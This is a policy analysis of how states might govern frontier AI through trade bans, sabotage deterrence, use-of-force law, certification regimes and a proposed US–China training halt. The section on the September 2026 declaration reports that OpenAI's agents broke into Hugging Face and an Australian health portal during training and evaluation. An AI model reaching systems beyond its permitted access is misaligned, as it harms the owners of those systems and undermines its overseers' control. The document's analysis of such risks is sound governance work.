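Import bans are harder to enforce on AI models than on refrigerators containing CFCs, because customs officers can test a refrigerator but a model's weights can cross a border as a file. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, yet anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's models and run them. A ban is better at reducing a developer's income than at preventing people from using its models, since banks, app stores and large businesses generally obey the law. It would have little effect on a developer that gives its models away, as several Chinese companies do, or one that reserves a model for its government.

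The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would also cover ordinary goods. If China were uncertified, for example, member countries would refuse a toaster that a Chinese factory had designed with a Chinese model. The threat would be very large, because China exports more than $3 trillion of goods a year, but inspectors would find no trace of the model in the toaster. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning imports of products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, and the use of AI would be even harder to detect. Such a ban could perhaps cover a few products whose makers already keep detailed design records, such as medicines and aircraft.

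Members might also fail to enforce bans that hurt their own importers. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement laws a condition of certification. A country that stopped enforcing the bans would then risk its own access to the market, so governments would have to act together to abandon the bans rather than to impose them.

### Limits in trade law

Trager and colleagues examine in an appendix whether restrictions on AI products and inputs would comply with international trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning imports or exports, or from discriminating between other members. Two exceptions matter most for AI. A government may restrict trade where necessary to protect human life or health, provided it does not discriminate arbitrarily, and it may act to protect its essential security interests.

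The most useful precedent on discrimination is the WTO dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it required essentially the same methods everywhere. The United States then accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. An AI regime would therefore have a better case if its members traded with any country whose controls were as effective as their own, much as Article 4(8) of the Montreal Protocol allows.

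Governments often prefer to justify trade restrictions on security grounds. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may review whether the WTO's security exception applies. The exception gives governments wide freedom in wartime or a comparable emergency, but a dispute about AI standards between countries at peace might not qualify. China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022 and has not obtained a ruling.

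Remote access to a model is usually a service, and a country's duties under trade law depend largely on which service markets it has promised to open. Antigua won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by withholding intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, a trivial sum for the United States.

Trade law is a fairly weak barrier to a determined coalition. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. The rules still influence governments that want others to obey them. China, for example, dropped its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case in 2014.

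### Retaliation by the largest economies

A large economy can retaliate against economic pressure, as China did in December 2024 when it answered new American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chip factories and arms manufacturers use these minerals, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

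In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklists to any company at least half owned by companies already on them. China then threatened broad controls on rare earths, which are essential for strong magnets. Within weeks, under a truce, China paused those controls and the United States agreed to roll back its new rule, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) dates the suspension to 12 November.

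US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said this September that national security export controls were "off the table" in trade talks, but the 2025 truce suggests that enough pressure can make them negotiable again. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the rule on rented chips. The ministry has since kept the mineral ban suspended until 27 January 2027. By late November it had neither retaliated nor persuaded the United States to withdraw the rule.

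Sanctions against the United States would be harder still. Other countries depend on American chips, and their banks need dollars for much of their business. In 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court over cases involving Americans and Israelis. The staff of an AI oversight body that ruled against an American company might fear the same treatment.

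### Which outsiders could economic pressure move?

The United States would join a regime only if it thought joining served its interests, and other countries could do little to change its mind with trade measures. China is more exposed to trade pressure, but four years of chip controls have not made it accept American terms. Offering chips might help in a negotiation, though less each year as Chinese production improves. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Beijing may not want many of them by then.

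Economic pressure is most likely to influence an outside state that depends on imported chips. Such a state cannot replace its suppliers quickly, and it has foreign investment and export markets to lose. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said shortly before the November rule that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing is consistent with American pressure, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. The rule states that the United States might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

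Economic pressure on an outsider depends on the United States and Taiwan both taking part, and on China being unable to supply that country itself. China sold Pakistan reactors when other suppliers would not, and it could likewise sell AI chips to an outsider once it made more than it needed at home, though such a surplus is unlikely before the 2030s. The demand also has to be reasonable. A government that could keep its AI industry by admitting inspectors would probably do so, but one told to close the industry down would have much less reason to agree. Even then, the pressure might take years to work, and it would not stop a hundred-day training run on chips the country already had.

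A company without a supportive state is just as vulnerable, and its suppliers can act faster. Bloomberg's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026) reported that on 23 November the US Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and several related businesses. American authorities had investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The listing blocks further shipments, and few banks or large customers would want to deal with a blacklisted company. Its owners could try to start again under another name, which is why rules on ownership matter.

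A decentralised network has much less to lose from economic pressure, because its members already own their hardware and it can pay them in cryptocurrency. Such pressure could keep the network small, but would probably not persuade its members to accept oversight.

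## Sabotage, deterrence and force

If economic pressure is too slow or weak, a government that fears the result of a training run might try to wreck it, or threaten to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival powers to do this to one another without a treaty. Scher and colleagues would include it in a treaty as a last resort against anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

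### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If only one state had superintelligence, it might be able to disarm its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would therefore sabotage any attempt to gain this advantage before it succeeded, and that a government expecting sabotage would not try. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres.

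MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to make a project fail before it is completed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Governments would need a strong motive to take such risks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance if China stayed only months behind or could steal the American model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could widen quickly once AI systems did all AI research. Nobody can test this yet, but fear of it might be enough to make a government act. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United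 States and China will intensify.

Even with the motive, deterrence depends on four further premises:

1. Each side can see what the other is building.
2. Sabotage can stop it.
3. The threat is credible.
4. Retaliation stays limited.

### Can rivals see the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each side watch the other's chips, data centres and scientists. Jason Ross Arnold objects, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that better algorithms may matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Misreading the other side's actions could also start a conflict. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might wrongly conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence and recommend sabotage. A government that feared such a mistake would have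 a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think the decisive phase would probably last months or years, long enough for rivals to notice, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular, because a state would need a credible threat to get inspections but cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot see. The critics have the stronger case here, since locating a data centre reveals little about what its owner is doing with it.

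Rivals would also have to know when to act. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as a red line, but Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can still deter, and cite American generals' warnings of a nuclear response to a destructive enough cyberattack. The comparison is only partly convincing, because companies automate their research gradually and for commercial reasons, and could cross the line without any official deciding to, whereas a government knows when it is about to attack a power grid.

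### Would sabotage work?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy of the model. An attack on hardware would have to be very thorough to stop a project. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about twelve times the chips needed for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP example run, so it could lose a site of that size and start again elsewhere. In a small sample of war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued development more slowly.

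Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that states could block the chip supply chain for months or years. Protecting everything would take money and time away from research. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that fear of a hidden backdoor might stop a government from trusting its own model with military work.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so delaying American work by that long could be enough to remove the lead, provided China's own work continued. Sabotage may not remain an option, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

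### Would anyone believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney note that governments regard training a model as legitimate and a missile attack on a data centre as unacceptable. China would also have to fear the US response, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the option of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

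Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes. They also note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that cyber commands prepare to disrupt it. This makes a threat of covert sabotage believable, but adds little credibility to a threat of missile strikes.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that even a credible threat would deter a state from continuing its AI project. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that the state loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend more on defence. A state that stopped by agreement would also lose somewhat less than one that was attacked, because it would keep its chips and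 could ask its rival to stop too.

### Would retaliation stay limited?

Delaney thinks an attack on AI infrastructure might seem more aggressive than intended, because that infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting this danger by agreeing on escalation steps in advance and building data centres far from cities. Starting with mild sabotage gives the target time to negotiate, but also to strengthen its defences.

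In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the American AI industry resilient to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would probably make war less likely, but would also leave other countries less able to stop a leading power that stayed outside a regime. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual threats are stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and has enough ability to sabotage it.

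Delaney puts numbers on a version of the argument in which the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

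0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney says this treats the premises as largely independent, but that assumption is unnecessary because each probability is already conditional on the earlier steps. The probabilities are one researcher's guesses, but a government planning such a project could hardly ignore a one-in-four chance of being forced to stop.

### The protective actions article

MIRI would move the red lines much earlier, to chip factories and large concentrations of chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, does this by banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and placing large clusters under inspection. Its Article XII covers what members may do if someone pursues superintelligence anyway.

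Any member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement's main limits, or is about to. The target need not be a member. The actions range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. Article XII sets several conditions:

- Except in emergencies, members must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
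- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical".
- It must not serve as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or wider military aims.
- The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, as soon as security permits.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed.
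- Other members agree not to retaliate, and the agreement's Executive Council reviews every action.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say they made the threat explicit to strengthen deterrence and allow limits on misuse. A separate article provides a faster way to settle suspicions about members. An accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council acted promptly, the procedure could finish early in a hundred-day run.

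The main weakness is that one state can attack on its own judgement, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so if either attacked, it would help judge its own action. If the council found an abuse, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions, but these penalties would be hard to impose on one of its two founders.

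The trigger is also unclear. Meta used about 38 times the permitted compute to train Llama 3.1, so a similar run would breach the agreement, but few people would call that model an attempt at superintelligence. A member would need other evidence of the developer's aim, and Article XII requires only that this evidence be "credible".

### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The Security Council may authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes it. Otherwise a state may use force only in self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". The ICJ said in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if using it would be, so MAIM's threats of missile strikes would need the same justification as the strikes themselves.

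Article XII relies on self-defence and claims that the speed of the danger may require early action. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. On the strictest reading, it must wait until an attack begins. Many governments accept defence against an imminent attack and cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a much wider right to act before the time and place of an attack were known, but many states rejected this. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council.

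Training a model is not an armed attack, and other states would rarely be able to show that an attack using the model was imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. States have never accepted such a broad claim of self-defence. When Israel called its 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

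A treaty could not remove this obstacle for attacks on states outside it, because those states have not given up their rights under the UN Charter. Under Article 103, Charter obligations also prevail over those in other treaties. Members could perhaps consent in advance to force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows intervention in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But that decision belongs to the union's assembly, whereas Article XII leaves it to a single state.

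Cyber operations can be illegal without amounting to an armed attack. The table gives the most likely legal position, though governments dispute the boundaries.

| Action against a foreign AI project | Probable legal status | How the target may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | No general ban, though some methods may be illegal | Protests, expulsions and prosecutions |
| Disrupting software without lasting damage | A breach of sovereignty for many governments, but not for the United Kingdom | Countermeasures without force |
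| Destroying hardware by cyber means | Probably a use of force | Countermeasures, and self-defence if the damage is grave enough |
| Bombing a data centre | A use of force, and normally an armed attack | Self-defence |

Countermeasures are otherwise illegal steps that a state may take in response to another state's illegal act. A member that broke the agreement could face them, but a state outside the agreement breaks no rule merely by training a model, so sabotaging its project would not count as a countermeasure. The United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, so it could claim a right to respond militarily if China destroyed American chips in a cyberattack.

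### Do attacks delay a programme or speed it up?

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents for Article XII. The attacks show that governments are willing to use force against weapons programmes, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack had set off a covert weapons programme that did not previously exist. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later, and only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

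Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. MIRI puts the loss at 11 per cent of the centrifuges the worm could have affected. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that American officials estimated the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. A year later the researcher Ivanka Barzashka used IAEA data to argue that the effect had been much smaller, because Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period.

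The strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites nine days later. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran responded in July by suspending cooperation with the agency, and the outside world lost much of its knowledge of the programme. Inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

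Israel's 2007 bombing of a reactor in Syria was a clearer success, as Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria had depended on North Korean help and had little nuclear industry of its own, whereas Iraq and Iran had more engineers and could try again.

A delay could hurt an AI developer more than a nuclear programme, because the frontier would keep moving while the developer rebuilt. But the delay would also make the next project easier to hide. After two more years of algorithmic progress, the example run might need only about 16,000 H100s, not far above the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. After an attack, the government would probably also try hard to conceal the new project.

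### A nuclear-armed outsider and a weak one

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. An attack on a Chinese data centre today would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that those officials did not face.

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed long-range bombers deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, so Ukraine risked much less by attacking than the United States or China would by starting a conflict. India and Pakistan have taken the opposite approach to MAIM. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every January.

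If the United States or China stayed outside international AI oversight, its rivals could plausibly use espionage and limited covert sabotage, which might slow its AI projects. Open strikes on them would make sense only to leaders who thought the projects were more dangerous than a possible nuclear war.

A non-nuclear state with a few data centres, imported chips and no powerful ally has far less protection. A strike could destroy most of its hardware, and it could not rebuild if suppliers refused to replace the chips. Other countries can usually apply pressure more safely by withholding chips. Force would add most to that pressure if the state were already well into a dangerous training run, but it would still be illegal without Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence. If the state did have a powerful ally, an attack could be much riskier.

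A company's host government can send in the police or cut the power. If it refuses to act, another state that bombed the company's data centre would be attacking the host's territory. The United States and some other countries claim a right to act against armed groups when the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, as they did in Syria from 2014. That right would still depend on an actual or imminent armed attack by the group, and training a model is neither. A decentralised network has no single site to bomb, and a state sabotaging it would have to break into computers in many countries, including some owned by its own citizens.

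## Proposals for a recognised international regime

Governments have not agreed on any regime that could recognise a frontier AI developer, but researchers and political leaders have proposed several. Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify states. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by political leaders, asks UN members to consider a new institution, which Norway's prime minister has compared to the IAEA. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt frontier training.

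| | Certification of states | Agency on the nuclear model | US–China coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do others recognise? | A state's AI laws and its ability to enforce them | Not settled; the IAEA checks what states declare | A member's right to own AI chips and do limited training |
| Who decides? | The board of an International AI Organization | Not settled | The United States and China, each with a veto |
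| Who inspects developers? | The home state's regulator, or the organisation if the state asks | Not settled; the IAEA uses international inspectors | Coalition inspectors, with American and Chinese officials on site |
| What do non-members lose? | Trade with members in AI products and chips | Nothing stated | AI chips and the machines to make them |

### Certifying states, not companies

Trager and colleagues set out the first full plan for certification in 2023. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would decide whether a country's laws meet a common standard and whether its regulator can enforce them. It would not approve companies or models itself. In the version they sketch, the country would issue three kinds of licence:

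- A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. It would describe the data, training method and hardware to the national regulator in advance, and the regulator would be able to check that the run took place on that hardware.
- The developer itself would need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules.
- The operator of a data centre with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would also need one. It would have to account for every chip it bought, refuse to rent to unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models.

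To hide a large training run, a developer would have to deceive the data centre's operator as well as the regulator, or persuade the operator to risk its own licence. But the plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could put its most sensitive project under military control and keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept this gap because they expect progress on military AI to be slower.

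Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and would not sell them chips. Trager and colleagues offer a stricter option, in which a country would have to write these bans into its own law to stay certified.

Sanctions usually suffer from free riding, because every country benefits from pressure on an outsider but would like others to bear the cost. The stricter version changes this incentive by taking away a country's certificate if it stops enforcing the bans. Suppose enforcement costs a country $1 billion a year, and its trade in AI products and chips with other members is worth $10 billion. If it stops enforcing the bans alone, it saves $1 billion but loses $10 billion. It gains only if members accounting for more than nine-tenths of that trade stop at the same time and keep trading with it. Abandoning the bans would therefore take the kind of coordination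 that enforcing sanctions normally takes.

### The aviation and shipping audits

The plan copies how governments oversee airlines. ICAO's auditors examine a country's aviation laws, how its regulator issues licences, and how it deals with safety problems. ICAO publishes the results but leaves enforcement to other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and can bar airlines based in countries that fail. China and the EU have adopted related policies.

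These audits can have a strong effect, though it takes time. In 2015, after ICAO found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight of its airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. ICAO also helps countries that fail. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff gave training there alongside experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States.

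The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits countries in a similar way. It cannot punish a country that falls short, but other countries' ports can turn away that country's ships, detain them or subject them to costly inspections. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, members must not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably than ships from member countries. This rule is a close precedent for the stricter version of the IAIO, because the treaty itself obliges members to apply its rules to outsiders.

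The IAIO would have to work faster than these auditors. Thailand needed more than two years to satisfy ICAO, and a frontier model can be out of date in less time than that.

### Would certification survive a powerful member's refusal?

The plan's main weakness is that it depends on a few large markets. For example, a second country with the same $10 billion of trade but enforcement costs of $6 billion would gain from leaving once members with just over 40 per cent of that trade had left. If the United States left, countries like this might follow, and each departure would make the next more likely. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could set off such a cascade.

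The IAIO's board would also have to be willing to decertify a powerful member. The FATF, one of the bodies Trager and colleagues base their plan on, has never listed the United States.

Another difficulty is that the leading countries would inspect their own companies. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to lift inspectors and said a certificate from the building's owner might not have the same credibility. They use the comparison to explain why a small state might ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, but it applies equally to the United States inspecting OpenAI.

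They defend national inspection as a way to protect secrets, because international inspectors in the best laboratories would see training methods that rivals want, whereas a national regulator could keep those methods within the country. They also suggest starting with a small group of countries, and note that any member could run its own checks on others, as the FAA does. These are good answers for a group of allies but less convincing for the United States and China, because neither would currently trust the other's regulator on anything important.

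The IAIO could be set up without a treaty. Trager and colleagues suggest an independent non-profit organisation like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. This structure could make it easier to include Taiwan, which cannot join a UN agency such as ICAO but already sits on ICANN's committee of governments as "Chinese Taipei".

### The September 2026 declaration

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the declaration on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The 22 original signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some news reports mistook the number of signatories for the number of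 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

No permanent member of the UN Security Council signed at the launch. The signatories still have some influence over the chip supply chain, since ASML is Dutch and the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's most advanced machines.

The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

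The declaration is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also does not call outright for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an institution.

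Støre made the comparison with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the text never mentions nuclear inspection. Under the IAEA model, states would declare their large data centres and training runs, international inspectors would check the declarations, and the agency would report violations to the Security Council. But "enable verification" could also mean something much weaker, such as approving the methods that national regulators use. The institution would then look more like the IAIO.

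Testing before release would probably have missed the incidents that worried the signatories. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal during internal training and evaluation, before any release. Australia's prime minister signed the declaration eleven days after OpenAI told his government about the portal.

A later proposal deals with this gap. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they want developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first. Governments could probably create this body more easily than an AI version of the IAEA, because it would not have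 to limit training.

Even this narrower idea has opponents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter that the EU AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, although the head of the European Commission had signed the September declaration.

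### Does the nuclear model suit AI?

Trager and colleagues doubt that the IAEA is a good model for AI. Under the NPT, only states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, whereas an AI agency's most important inspections would be in the United States and China. The nuclear powers also had a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, but the leading AI powers are competing with each other. Some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets, and a rival could learn far more in an AI laboratory. Enforcement through the Security Council would be slow and political, and the United States or China could veto action against itself.

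Two IAEA practices partly answer these objections. The IAEA guarantees seats on its board to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI agency could use the same rule to give the leaders some control. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA also learned to handle secret intelligence from its members by restricting it to a few staff and punishing leaks. With similar measures in place, a leading power might share some information with an AI agency, but it would not open its best laboratory to the agency, and the measures do not address the veto.

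An agency might also be set up too late. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. Aguirre (2026), responding for the American campaign group Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' call but said the urgency required practical solutions.

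The IAEA's history supports Spielkamp on timing. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and it began work in July 1957, but it could not inspect all the nuclear material in most countries until after the NPT took effect in 1970. Existing laws can be used at once against companies in Europe and America, but they do little about a developer whose home country has no such laws. Enforcing them is therefore a useful first step but not a substitute for an international regime.

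### A coalition to halt frontier training

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft agreement gives members the right to own AI chips and use existing models, but bans nearly all frontier training. The main training limits are:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
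| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors review the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Members would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site. The limit is so low because a smaller group would need years to break the training ban. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need:

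10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues estimate two years, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic that an H100 can do twice as fast. On either assumption, 16 H100s could pass the 10²² threshold unnoticed in one to three weeks, but Scher and colleagues consider models of that size harmless so far.

Pooling is the more serious loophole. Ten owners with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months at the slower rate, if they lost little time to communication. The agreement forbids this, but satellites and electricity records are of little use for detecting such small sites, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informers.

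### Limits on research and on chips for non-members

The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that without such limits, the number of chips needed for a dangerous model would keep falling until ordinary computers were enough. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or around two years of normal progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce the limits. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

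Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and the machines that make them. Even members would need American and Chinese consent to buy the machines, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres, though the coalition could stop this too.

Non-members might face the protective actions in Article XII as well as a loss of trade. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a non-member that trained another model like Llama 3.1 could become a target. This presumption makes the trigger for those actions clearer than Article XII does on its own, but also very broad.

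### Would Washington and Beijing agree, and could they trust each other?

The obvious objection is that neither government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to stop. The United States would also have to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade leaders who understood it, and that governments could begin with smaller steps. Fortune (2026) reports a common fear that a pause would help China, but some experts it cites answer that both sides should accept limits and verification, as in nuclear arms control.

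This answer depends on leaders coming to believe the danger is that large. The incidents of 2026 led to talks between the two governments but no limits on training.

Even governments that believed it would worry about breakout time, the time between deciding to break a limit and reaching the prohibited capability, because members would keep their chips. A million H100s in one network, at 40 per cent utilisation, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 42 minutes and complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP example run in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and chip factories could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they want people to be able to keep using existing AI. They rely instead on constant monitoring, slow connections between chips and perhaps remote shutdown, most of which engineers have not yet shown to work against a determined government.

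They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The treaty shows that rivals will sometimes accept limits below what they already have. But one country's withdrawal can end such limits, as happened when Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed two years later. A new battleship took years to build, so other countries had far more warning of a rival's buildup than members of an AI agreement would.

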